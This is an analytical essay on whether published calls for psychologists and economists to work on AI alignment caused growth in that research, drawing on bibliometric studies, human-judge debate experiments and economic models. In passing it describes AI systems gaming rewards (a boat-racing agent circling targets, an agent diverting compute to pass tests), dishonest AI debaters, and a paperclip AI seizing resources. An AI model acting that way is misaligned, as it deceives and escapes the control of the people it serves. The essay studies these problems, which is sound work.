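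In *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2024) compared papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, with other AI papers from 2017 to 2023, and included the social sciences. Papers on generative AI surged from 2022, and art, sociology and psychology made up a larger share of them than of other AI papers. Jedlička summarises the study as showing especially strong growth in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts.

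That summary slightly overstates what the comparison shows. Suppose psychologists wrote 2% of other AI papers and 4% of those on generative AI. Psychology's AI research would then lean toward generative AI, but the percentages would not show whether it was growing faster than AI research in economics or medicine. Even so, the finding is good reason to expect a jump in psychology's AI papers from 2023 onward that was unrelated to an appeal from 2019.

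### Why level and growth give different rankings

In the selection claim, a discipline moving toward AI "faster" than others could mean that AI had reached a larger share of its papers or that this share was rising more quickly. The two measures can rank disciplines in almost opposite orders.

Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI adoption in the arts and humanities grew twelvefold between 2005 and 2024 but remained below 1%. Adoption in control and systems engineering grew only 2.9-fold, the least of all 46 fields, yet it was the second highest, after computer science. A few extra papers can multiply a field's share many times if it starts near zero, but a share that starts at 10% cannot grow twelvefold because it would exceed 100%.

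Growth multiples are also unreliable when the starting share is tiny. If the share of arts and humanities works using AI grew twelvefold to less than 1%, then fewer than one work in 1,000 used AI in 2005. At that level, a few misclassified papers could change the measured growth from twelvefold to sixfold or twentyfold.

Measuring growth in percentage points instead avoids this difficulty but favours the disciplines that were already ahead. A rise from 10% to 12% counts for more than a rise from 0.1% to 1%, even though the second is a tenfold increase. For the selection claim, proportional growth better reflects whether a discipline was already moving toward AI. But an author looking for a receptive audience might care more about how many of a discipline's members already work with AI, so a fair test should report both rankings.

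### Did the appeals go to the fastest-moving disciplines?

Testing the effect of the first appeals requires data that end before those appeals could have had much effect. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023) has the best available data, covering 74.6 million publications in 19 disciplines from 1960 to 2019. For each discipline and year, Gao and Wang counted how often phrases such as "deep learning" appeared in titles and abstracts. They multiplied each phrase's frequency by its frequency in AI research and summed the results, so phrases central to AI count for more than marginal ones. They call the total a measure of AI's direct impact, but they acknowledge that some of the papers may only discuss AI, so it is closer to a measure of engagement than of adoption.

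The scores rose sharply from 2015 in many disciplines. Computer science, engineering and mathematics scored highest, and Gao and Wang cite economics and sociology as examples of low scores overall. Among the social sciences, they single out business, psychology and sociology for their increase after 2015, and also list economics among the disciplines where AI's impact had grown.

| Discipline | Named in an appeal | AI terms up to 2019, from Gao and Wang | AI adoption in 2024, from Castro-Torres and colleagues |
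|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 2019 | no separate score | 10% |
| Psychology | 2019 | rising after 2015 | below 5.7% |
| Economics | 2018, 2019 and 2023–2025 | low, but rising | below 5.7% |
| Business | no | rising after 2015 | 5.7% |
| Sociology | only as part of social science | low, but rising after 2015 | not stated |
| Education | no | no separate score | below 1% |

The appeals of 2018 and 2019 named three of the 19 disciplines: psychology, economics and political science. (Neuroscience and law are not among the 19.) If we exclude computer science, since the appeals sought help from outside it, and rank the other 18 from highest score to lowest, only 31 of the 816 possible sets of three disciplines (about 4%) have ranks that add up to 13 or less. A total that low would be good evidence that the appeals tended to name disciplines already close to AI. With only three disciplines,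 the test can detect a strong preference, such as ranks of 2nd, 4th and 7th, but not a mild one, such as 3rd, 6th and 9th.

Psychology, political science and economics almost certainly fail the test based on level of AI use. Engineering and mathematics rank first and second, so psychology and political science could rank no higher than third and fourth. Even then, economics would have to rank sixth or higher for the three to pass, which is unlikely, given that Gao and Wang use it as an example of a low score. The early appeals therefore did not go mainly to the disciplines where AI was already most common.

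The question of growth is still open. Psychology was rising, which fits the selection claim, but so were business and sociology, which none of the appeals named. This looks more like a general movement across the social sciences than a reason to pick out psychology. Gao and Wang describe these increases without ranking them, but they have published the data behind their charts, so another researcher could calculate each discipline's growth from 2015 to 2018 and apply the same test.

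A discipline's score can also rise without its own members changing what they do. Gao and Wang looked at multi-author AI papers in disciplines other than computer science. Specialists in the discipline wrote about 40% of these papers without computer scientists and about a third with them. The remaining quarter or so had no author who mainly published in the discipline. If the same was true of psychology, part of its rise came from people who were not the audience for an appeal to psychologists.

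Neuroscience is the strongest evidence that the calls selected disciplines already moving toward AI, because Irving and Askell named it in 2019 and in 2024 it had the highest AI adoption in the life sciences. But it was one of seven fields on their list, and the 2024 figure doesn't measure adoption in 2019.

The later appeals to economists need a later baseline that includes the first effects of ChatGPT. In 2024 economists were using AI less than business researchers, who had received no appeal, so adoption is no evidence that Korinek or UK AISI had picked the social science that was furthest ahead. Economics might rank higher on engagement, because economists can write a great deal about AI's effects on jobs and growth without using it in their research. Duede and colleagues chart engagement in economics up to 2022. Their data would work as a baseline for Siegmann's agenda but end too early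 for the appeals of 2024 and 2025.

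## Testing the timing in psychology: the 2019 call for social scientists

Psychology is the best field for testing an appeal's effect by its timing. Irving and Askell published their call to social scientists on 19 February 2019, 45 months before ChatGPT came out. Psychologists could respond to the call during those months, before ChatGPT drew many of them to AI. If the call had a large effect, they should have produced noticeable alignment work in that period or soon after.

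The window has fewer other influences than later ones, but it isn't free of them. In mid-2020, about 16 months into it, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text and answer questions. Some psychologists took an interest in GPT-3 well before ChatGPT made such models famous.

### Why alignment researchers wanted experiments on people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* starts from the difficulty of writing human values down as rules. Developers can instead ask people a very large number of questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model to predict the answers, and train an AI system to act in ways that the model rates highly. If people always answered correctly, the only uncertainty would be about the machine learning. But people lack knowledge, have biases and may answer differently when a question is asked differently, so whether the method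 works also depends partly on human psychology. Irving and Askell argued that only experiments could settle that part.

The 2019 call's main example was debate, a proposed way of training AI systems in which two systems give competing answers to a question and argue about them in front of a human judge. Each system learns to win, whether or not its answer is true. The hope is that an honest debater can expose a lie in a way the judge can follow, so that telling the truth becomes the best way to win. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if they hadn't thought of the passport themselves.

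Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It could help a careful judge reach correct answers they would never have found alone, but a judge with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, might reward the more misleading debater. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether ordinary people were above it. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether training improves judges, whether teams judge better than individuals, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others.

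In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experiment needed no machine learning, so a psychologist with a laboratory could have started immediately. If few psychologists ran such experiments in 2019 and 2020, the technology of the time wasn't the reason.

A self-described social scientist, commenting on *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, objected that the agenda looked "a lot more like cognitive science" and left out how people form ethical judgments in particular societies. If the commenter was right, sociologists and anthropologists had little to respond to, and any effect would appear mainly in psychology and cognitive science.

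### When the appeal began

The publication of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019 is probably too late a start date for a timing test. Irving and Askell had presented the work at a conference in London in 2018. They thanked many social scientists for conversations during the writing, including Philip Tetlock, known for research on forecasting, and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, several of its researchers had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Any of these people could have begun a project before the paper was published. A test that used the publication date would count such a project as part of the earlier trend and understate the paper's effect.

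*AI safety via debate*, the 2018 paper that introduced the debate method, could also explain experiments that came after the 2019 call. In it, Irving and two colleagues said they wanted to test the method with real people as soon as possible. A 2020 experiment on human judges might be a response to that paper by researchers who never read the call. The two texts appeared only nine months apart, so yearly counts can't separate their effects.

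A small amount of this kind of work existed even before 2019. Irving and Askell cited Ought's Factored Cognition project, research on learning the preferences of people who plan badly or overvalue immediate rewards, and a comparison of ways to collect demonstrations from fallible human supervisors.

According to the announcement, OpenAI also planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. Timing alone therefore couldn't separate the influence of the text from that of the jobs.

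### Human judges before ChatGPT

The work closest to the request consists of experiments in which people judge arguments about questions they couldn't answer alone. Several appeared during the 45 months, and AI organisations ran the first of them.

OpenAI's own team began testing debates in the second half of 2019, using physics puzzles that confuse most non-experts. One person argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often dodge questions or exploit an ambiguous word, so the team kept changing the rules. One new rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a word halfway through.

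In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano then described a problem that the new rules did not solve. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a few errors that neither debater could locate. The honest debater would know that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show the judge where the argument failed. They thought the approaches they were considering next would be better studied through machine learning experiments or theory than through experiments on people. So less than two years after the call, some of the researchers closest to it already favored other methods for their next work. Beth Barnes had also come from AI research. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, introduced Barnes as a former research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist.

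Ought (2020) tested a related method by breaking arguments about film reviews into small steps and asking different people to judge each step without seeing the others. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges also saw evidence and rebuttals, the method distinguished some true claims from false ones, but the judges disagreed so much that the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers. Since Ought was already doing such work before February 2019, this experiment is weak evidence that the call had an effect.

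The next group, university researchers Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), gave people one written argument for each of two possible answers about a text and found that the arguments did not help. They reported this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they added a round of rebuttals and again found no benefit. They chose the 16 judges for the second experiment from a pool of 32 for the quality of their earlier answers, so weak judges probably don't explain the result.

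None of these teams listed a psychology department, so counted by department, psychology did not respond in this line of research at any point in the 45 months. A count by doctoral training could give a different answer, and psychologists may have done other kinds of alignment work in those years. But Irving and Askell described human-judge experiments in the most detail, and the people who ran those experiments were mostly already close to AI research.

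### Human judges after ChatGPT

The first clearly positive result came a year after ChatGPT. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading questions from the same collection as Parrish and colleagues, but its judges could not read the story and saw only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges could also question the debaters and decide when to stop. The judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. That advantage disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

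Later results were also mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a study by Khan and colleagues in which human judges became more accurate as the AI debaters grew stronger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports mostly negative findings from another 2024 study, in which human judges with no coding experience watched language models debate about code.

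In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which people know that a model is usually but not always right. Participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, participants searched the web to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

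*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent experiment. Participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model. Accuracy rose after a debate but not after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group's lower starting accuracy (41%, compared with 51% for the single-adviser group) weakens this comparison because it left that group more room to improve.

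| Date | Study | Where the authors worked | Human judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Ought | AI safety organisation | 2,722 judgments | 69% accuracy at the best settings, against 55% without evidence |
| April 2022 | Parrish and colleagues | New York and Stony Brook universities | Crowdworkers | No benefit from one round of arguments |
| October 2022 | Parrish and colleagues | The same universities | 16 people | 72% correct with arguments and rebuttals, 75% without |
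| November 2023 | Michael and colleagues | New York University, Cohere, Anthropic | Drawn from 19 participants, six of them from the research team | 84% correct with debate, 74% with one adviser |
| July 2025 | Recchia and colleagues | Research companies and two computer science departments | 192 people in the first study | No overall benefit |
| October 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Universities and institutes, two of them in neuroscience | 507 people across five experiments | 41% correct before debate, 58% after |

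These experiments became much larger after ChatGPT. Language models complicate the timing test, but they also made the experiments easier to run. Irving and Askell had worried about finding debaters who knew a subject and could also lie convincingly about it. Parrish and colleagues had to hire professional writers, and Michael and colleagues recruited members of a university debating team, but Carro and colleagues could generate 200 debates with a language model. An experiment with 507 people might therefore have been impractical in 2019, even if many psychologists had read the call.

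### Few jobs for those who wanted to respond

A call can persuade people who then find no way to act on it. Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, spent several years looking for ways social scientists could reduce the risks of AI. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, posted on 20 July 2022, 41 months after the call, Gates (2022) argued that readers had taken the title of Irving and Askell's paper too broadly. Gates thought the paper described a specialised role for people with roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science who could program and work closely with machine learning researchers. Gates tentatively put the number of such openings at "0-2 per year?"

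At that rate, at most seven or eight jobs would have opened in the 45 months before ChatGPT's release. If each new employee had published one alignment paper a year, together they would have added only a few papers a year to psychology's output.

Gates's other observations are consistent with this. By September 2021, Gates had reported in *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* that OpenAI and Ought once advertised such jobs but, as far as Gates knew, no longer did this work. DeepMind was hiring in 2022, but for only one position. An applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with human participants. Irving and Askell had described experiments that required no machine learning background, but at least one employer seems to have selected applicants for that background.

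More people were interested in the work than there were jobs for. About 30 people answered the 2021 post, many of them willing to do research without pay, and Gates took on eight students. Most of the proposed projects were about how people think about AI risk or how to get more people involved, so few would have counted as alignment work. Still, the response suggests that some people could have been persuaded even if the number of papers stayed flat.

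Gates's estimate is one person's guess, and it covers only jobs at AI organisations. University psychologists already had salaries, laboratories and participants, so they could have run a debate experiment without a new job. The shortage of jobs explains why few people changed careers, but not why so few established psychologists tried the experiments. Irving, by then at DeepMind, replied to Gates's earlier post that he was working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology, so some collaborations existed outside the published experiments.

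### Psychologists turn to language models

Psychologists took up language models in large numbers, but mostly to answer other questions. This kind of research began before ChatGPT, although the chatbot gave many more psychologists a reason to try it. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, two cognitive scientists in Germany, tested GPT-3 on standard reasoning and decision-making tasks and posted the results in June 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out and five months before ChatGPT. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a study that tested language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes.

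Most such studies are not alignment work. An experiment on whether a model makes the same reasoning errors as people raises psychology's AI engagement, and a study that replaces human participants with a language model also raises its AI adoption. But neither examines how to make a system do what people intend or how well people can supervise it, so the psychological testing of chatbots could have grown greatly without adding any alignment papers.

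Research on how people work with AI is harder to classify. Psychologists and engineers have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. These far outnumber the debate experiments if they all count as research on how well people supervise AI. But hardly any remain if we count only studies explicitly about overseeing systems more capable than the overseer, since Recchia and colleagues found little work on cognitive biases in that setting.

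The choice of definition also affects the timing test. Research on automation bias was well established before 2019, so a count that includes it starts from a much higher base and would probably have risen without the call. A narrow count matches the call's request more closely but includes so few papers that a single laboratory could double it. An analyst should choose a definition before looking at the yearly counts, since afterwards it would be easy to pick one because its trend changes in 2020.

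By 2026, the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting included a paper on alignment, *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, which a psychology laboratory at the University of Edinburgh lists among its publications. Its abstract presents the subject as urgent because AI systems now outperform people at competition mathematics and can carry out hours of programming on their own. That motive points to the background trend more than to the 2019 call, though authors rarely use an abstract to explain who first interested them in a topic.

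Other recent texts suggest that much of the original request is still unmet. Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* returned to the threshold that Irving and Askell had proposed and called human experiments on it a "key need". In 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues wrote in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social properties of the judgments used to train AI remain "strikingly under-examined". Irving co-wrote the second paper, so he is partly repeating his own request, and anyone asking for more research has a reason to stress how little exists. But having asked for such work in 2019, he would also have had a reason to mention a strong response if there had been one. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving is now chief scientist, includes cognitive science in its research agenda, which makes any increase after 2025 harder to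 credit to the 2019 text.

### A test with two breaks

An interrupted time series tests whether a yearly count departs from its earlier trend after a dated event. For psychology the test needs two possible breaks, one for the call and one for ChatGPT. A simple version is:

log(expected papers) = *a* + *b* × (year) + *c* × (years since the call) + *d* × (years since ChatGPT)

The last two terms are zero until their respective events. On this logarithmic scale, *b* is the growth rate before 2019, *c* is the change in that rate after the call, and *d* is the further change after ChatGPT. If the call had made psychologists' alignment publications grow faster, *c* would be above zero.

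Nobody has published such counts for psychology, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the count grew by 25% a year and reached 25 papers in 2018. The table compares a continuation of that trend with what psychologists later published in this example.

| Year | Predicted by the earlier trend | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 33 | 2 |
| 2020 | 39 | 44 | 5 |
| 2021 | 49 | 58 | 9 |
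| 2022 | 61 | 75 | 14 |
| 2023 | 76 | 150 | 74 |
| 2024 | 95 | 260 | 165 |

By the end of 2022, psychologists had published about 30 more papers than the trend predicted. An analyst who allowed for only one break in the trend, in 2019, would also count the later excess and attribute about 268 extra papers to the call, even though 89% of them appeared after ChatGPT's release.

Even with the second break, the estimate for 2023 and 2024 depends on what the analyst assumes the call would have done without ChatGPT. Between 2018 and 2022 the observed count grew by about 32% a year. If that rate had continued, psychologists would have published about 229 papers in 2023 and 2024, 57 more than the original trend predicts. The call would then account for about 87 extra papers over the six years and ChatGPT for about 181. If the effect of the call had faded by the end of 2022, the call would account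 for only the 30 extra papers published before 2023.

Even those 30 extra papers depend on the estimated growth rate. If the true rate before 2019 was 32% rather than 25%, the trend alone would predict 210 papers for 2019 to 2022, the same number as in the example. An analyst with only five years of earlier counts, rising from 10 in 2014 to 25 in 2018, could not rule this out. If papers appear independently, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from about 7% to 46%.

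With a baseline that short, the test could distinguish the call's effect from chance only if the call had roughly doubled the number of papers in 2019 to 2022. Ten years of earlier counts would lower that threshold to an increase of about 60%, but only if growth had been steady throughout. AI research in the social sciences sped up around 2016, so a longer baseline could introduce a different error. Gates's estimate of jobs implies a response far too small for this test to detect.

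### How publication lag moves both breaks

The formula leaves out publication lag, the time between an event and the papers it prompts. Michael and colleagues ran their first pilots in autumn 2022, collected their main data from February to August 2023 and released the paper that November. That is about a year from pilot to preprint, not counting planning. A psychologist who started a similar project on the day of the call would have published in early 2020 at the earliest.

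In the invented example, a lag of one year means that the call can't explain the two extra papers in 2019. The analyst should therefore move the first break to 2020 and project 25% growth from the 33 papers of 2019. The excess up to 2022 then falls from 30 papers to about 20, and with a lag of two years it falls to about 9. The observed papers are the same each time, so an analyst who tried several lags and reported only one could make the call look about three times as influential by choosing no lag instead of two years.

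If every project took a year, both breaks would move a year later, to early 2020 and late 2023, and would still be 45 months apart. But research on chatbots is probably faster than the research the call asked for. A psychologist can give a chatbot a written test in an afternoon, and Kosinski's study appeared only about two months after ChatGPT. Experiments in which people debate one another take much longer. If the first responses to the call appeared after a year and the first responses to ChatGPT after two months, the clean period for publications would shrink to about 35 months.

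It would shrink further if the call worked mainly by changing careers. A student who read it in 2019, entered a doctoral programme in 2020 and published a first alignment experiment in 2023 would have been influenced by the call, but the paper would appear during the wave that followed ChatGPT. A test based on publication dates would also place Michael and colleagues' experiment in the ChatGPT period, because they published it a year after ChatGPT's release, even though they had started piloting it around the time of that release or earlier.

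Dating projects by when they began would reduce both errors. Psychologists often register their plans before collecting data, and experiments on people usually need approval from an ethics committee, so many studies have a dated record of their start. An analyst could use those dates to count the alignment projects that psychologists began between February 2019 and November 2022. The count could still include projects inspired by the 2018 debate paper or by GPT-3, but it would exclude those that began only because of ChatGPT.

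## Testing the timing in economics

Appeals to economists came in a long series from 2018 to 2026, so economics has no equivalent of the 45 months between psychology's main appeal and ChatGPT. An interrupted time series would need a separate break for each appeal, and some appeals came only a few months apart. But economists have left a good record of what they were working on and what they thought their colleagues were neglecting. We can use that record to test whether the order was reversed, with the discipline's own turn to alignment prompting the appeals.

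### Two alignment papers before the first appeal

Economists began to organise research on AI more than five years before ChatGPT. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates much of the profession's new work, held its first conference on the subject in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The invitation described a group of 30 leading economists who would set a research agenda for the next 20 years. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covered growth, jobs, income distribution, competition and privacy.

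The invitation was a kind of appeal, but it didn't ask for alignment work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote in the *Introduction* to the conference volume that there was still little economics research on AI. Several chapters touched on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, but none focused on it. A year later the same organisers and Catherine Tucker ran a workshop for young scholars, whose programme opens with a session on the research agenda (NBER, 2018). Some of the background trend in economics therefore came from economists recruiting other economists, with far better-known backers than the early alignment appeals had.

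Joshua Gans, one of the conference organisers, wrote a paper on controlling AI that same autumn, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017). It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes all the world's resources to do so. Gans modelled an economy in which stronger agents can take what weaker ones own. The paperclip AI begins with no power, and to gain power as fast as possible it would have to switch on a second AI that specialises in acquiring it. The second AI would then be stronger than the first and have a different goal, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem as its human makers and would leave the second AI switched off. The result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs, and Gans accepts that it fails if an AI can gain power directly.

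Gans explained the paper's origin in a blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017). He wrote that the paperclip argument worried him as an economist, because economists know how hard it is to align one party's incentives with another's, but that something about the argument had always bothered him. He mentioned no request from alignment researchers.

The second early paper came from a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared an AI system's instructions to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Courts and customs fill such gaps for people, but an AI system trained on an incomplete reward has nothing comparable. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing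 game, the system circled around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that can fill gaps the way people do. They were offering ideas from economics and law to AI researchers, which is roughly the opposite of appealing to economists.

Van Merwijk posted *Alignment problems for economists* in July 2018, after both papers, and a reader replied with a link to Gans's. The first appeal therefore came after the first alignment papers with an economist among their authors, but that doesn't establish that it followed an existing trend. Two papers are too few to show a trend, and they came from one small circle, since Gans thanks both Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for comments. Van Merwijk also wrote the post because economists who liked the subject were staying away from it.

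### What economists said about their own neglect

Several economists said their profession was paying little attention to advanced AI. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, wrote that the idea of losing control over an AI was "profoundly economic" but that his colleagues had paid it little attention. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, collected similar remarks. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek had written in 2020 that economists gave little direct attention to the possibility that AI would radically change growth or cause a catastrophe. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, had complained in 2021 that macroeconomists wrote a lot about robots but very little about the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology and growth.

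These remarks are weaker evidence about alignment than they look when collected together. Nordhaus was writing about growth, Trammell and Korinek about growth and catastrophe, and only Gans about control. Naudé repeated in November 2022 that economists had contributed little to solving the alignment problem, but the source was Gans's remark from 2018, which can't show what happened in the four years between. RePEc, a free index of economics research, lists only three citations for the NBER version of Gans's paper, Gans (2018), which is some separate evidence that the paper attracted little interest.

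Work on growth was moving faster. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed models in which AI speeds up growth enormously or drives wages towards zero. In the introduction, which the Global Priorities Institute (2021) shared the following February, they wrote that most studies still dealt with moderate, immediate effects, but that economists had recently begun to explore more extreme possibilities in earnest. The survey started as a working paper at the institute, then entered the NBER's series and was accepted by the *Annual Review of Economics*.

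A few papers closer to alignment also appeared before ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, in circulation by early 2020, studied how economic growth affects the risk of human extinction, with AI as one possible source of that risk. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguished the problem of getting an AI system to pursue its operator's goals from the problem of getting it to pursue society's.

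Both papers came out after van Merwijk's post, but there is no sign that the post prompted either. Aschenbrenner thanks Trammell for mentoring, and the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for support. These acknowledgements point to a network of people and organisations already concerned with catastrophic risk. Korinek was already familiar with AI, having been on the programme of the 2017 conference.

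### How much of the later growth concerned alignment

AI was "by far, the hottest topic" at the January 2025 annual meeting of the American Economic Association, the profession's largest gathering, according to NHPR's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a sea change over a few years in how many economists studied AI and how many used it. The papers in the report are about jobs, productivity and inequality, and the report doesn't mention alignment.

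The NBER's books changed in a similar way. Its first conference volume was about the economics of AI, while the 2025 volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, was devoted to questions that Trammell and Korinek had found neglected five years earlier. The new title is still little evidence of work on alignment. The chapter by Coyle and Poquiz (2025), for example, is about how to measure AI in economic statistics.

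RePEc also issues a report on new AI working papers, usually weekly. *Report NEP-AIN-2026-06-29* (2026) lists 22 papers. Judging by their titles, at least eight concern work, wages or the adoption of AI, and about five concern finance. None is about catastrophic risk or designing incentives for AI systems. The closest is probably a comparison of how algorithms and people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

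A single issue can't show that economists have ignored alignment. If 1% of economists' AI papers were about it, about 80% of 22-paper issues would contain none. If this issue is treated as a random sample, the true share could be as high as 13%. A researcher could classify every issue in the archive to build a time series, but the archive wouldn't include every relevant paper. RePEc lists the NBER version of Gans's paper under microeconomics, so a count based on the AI report alone could miss one of the earliest relevant papers.

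### Which texts asked for alignment work

Several well-known calls to economists turn out not to ask for alignment work at all.

| Date | Text | Did it ask for alignment work? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | NBER conference invitation | No, for a research agenda on AI economics |
| July 2018 | Van Merwijk | Yes |
| February 2019 | Irving and Askell | Yes, with economics as one of seven fields |
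| November 2022 | Naudé | Partly, along with work on growth and existential risk |
| August 2023 | Siegmann | Partly, along with work on governance |
| September 2024 | Korinek | Yes, in a short passage |
| August 2025 | UK AISI | Yes |
| February 2026 | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Partly, along with limits on growth |
| By May 2026 | Becker | No, for forecasts of AI progress and policy responses |
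| July 2026 | Statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab | No, for research and policy on economic impacts |

Unusually, Naudé wanted economists to contribute more to the subject of existential risk from AI even though he regarded that risk as still science fiction. He did not want the subject left to the philosophers he called fanatical. His paper is almost useless for a timing test because it came out in the same month as ChatGPT.

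*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) was aimed partly at post-growth researchers, who study how societies could prosper without continual economic growth. It describes alignment as both an economic and a technical problem and calls for economists to start work on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. An economist could respond with a study of energy use or inequality, which would not be alignment work.

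### The broadest appeal came last

The July 2026 statement fits the reverse order well, with the research coming before the call. AI had dominated the profession's annual meeting eighteen months earlier, and RePEc's list from two weeks before the statement is already full of the research on economic impacts that the statement called for. Three of the statement's four organisers, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, had taken part in the NBER conference almost nine years earlier. Brynjolfsson spoke of "a notable change in the profession", according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* (2026).

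The organisers gave a different reason for acting. In the announcement, Brynjolfsson said that AI was advancing far faster than economists' understanding of its effects. The change in the profession probably does more to explain how they gathered so many signatures than why they wanted a statement. The statement can't have caused the growth in AI economics that came before it.

Becker also wrote after economists had turned to AI in large numbers, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought they were studying the wrong things. He wanted randomised trials of AI on real technical work, surveys of how AI changes workers' productivity over time, and models of how far it speeds up AI research. His call came late, but it did not follow the direction of economists' existing work.

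The 2017 NBER conference was also a call for research, and most of the economics research on AI, jobs and growth came after it. If the question were whether the NBER created the economics of AI, this timing would be compatible with a large effect.

### Counting only catastrophic risk and incentives

The verdict changes with the kind of research that counts. Economists' work on AI can be divided roughly into four topics.

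| Topic | Early work by economists | Calls that asked for it | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and productivity | 2017 conference | 2017 invitation, July 2026 statement | Most of the work came before the statement |
| Growth | 2017 conference | 2017 invitation, Naudé, Becker, July 2026 statement | Much of the work came before the last three |
| Catastrophic risk | Gans, Aschenbrenner | Naudé | A little work came first, and more followed |
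| Incentives of AI systems | Gans, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Van Merwijk, Siegmann, Korinek, UK AISI | Two papers came before the first appeal, and most came after it |

Work in economics was growing quickly long before the largest appeal if all four topics count. But if only the last two count, most of the papers came after several of the smaller appeals, so we can't simply say that the work came before the appeals.

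Even the last two topics include more than alignment work. Much of the research on catastrophic risk is about how much danger society should accept or how much it should spend to avoid it. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates in one paper that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't help anyone make an AI system do what people intend. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* comes closer to alignment because it examines what incentives a misaligned superintelligence would have to help or harm people if nobody could enforce a contract against it. Gans had asked a similar question eight years earlier.

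The most recent example on incentives is a model by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. In Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* of it from useful work to a task nobody authorised, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It chooses *b* to maximise

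*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

where *f*(*b*) is the value of the test score to the agent and *m* is the share of income that people can expect to keep. Diversion by all the agents together raises the probability *q* of a disaster that leaves only a fraction *ρ* of output, so *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

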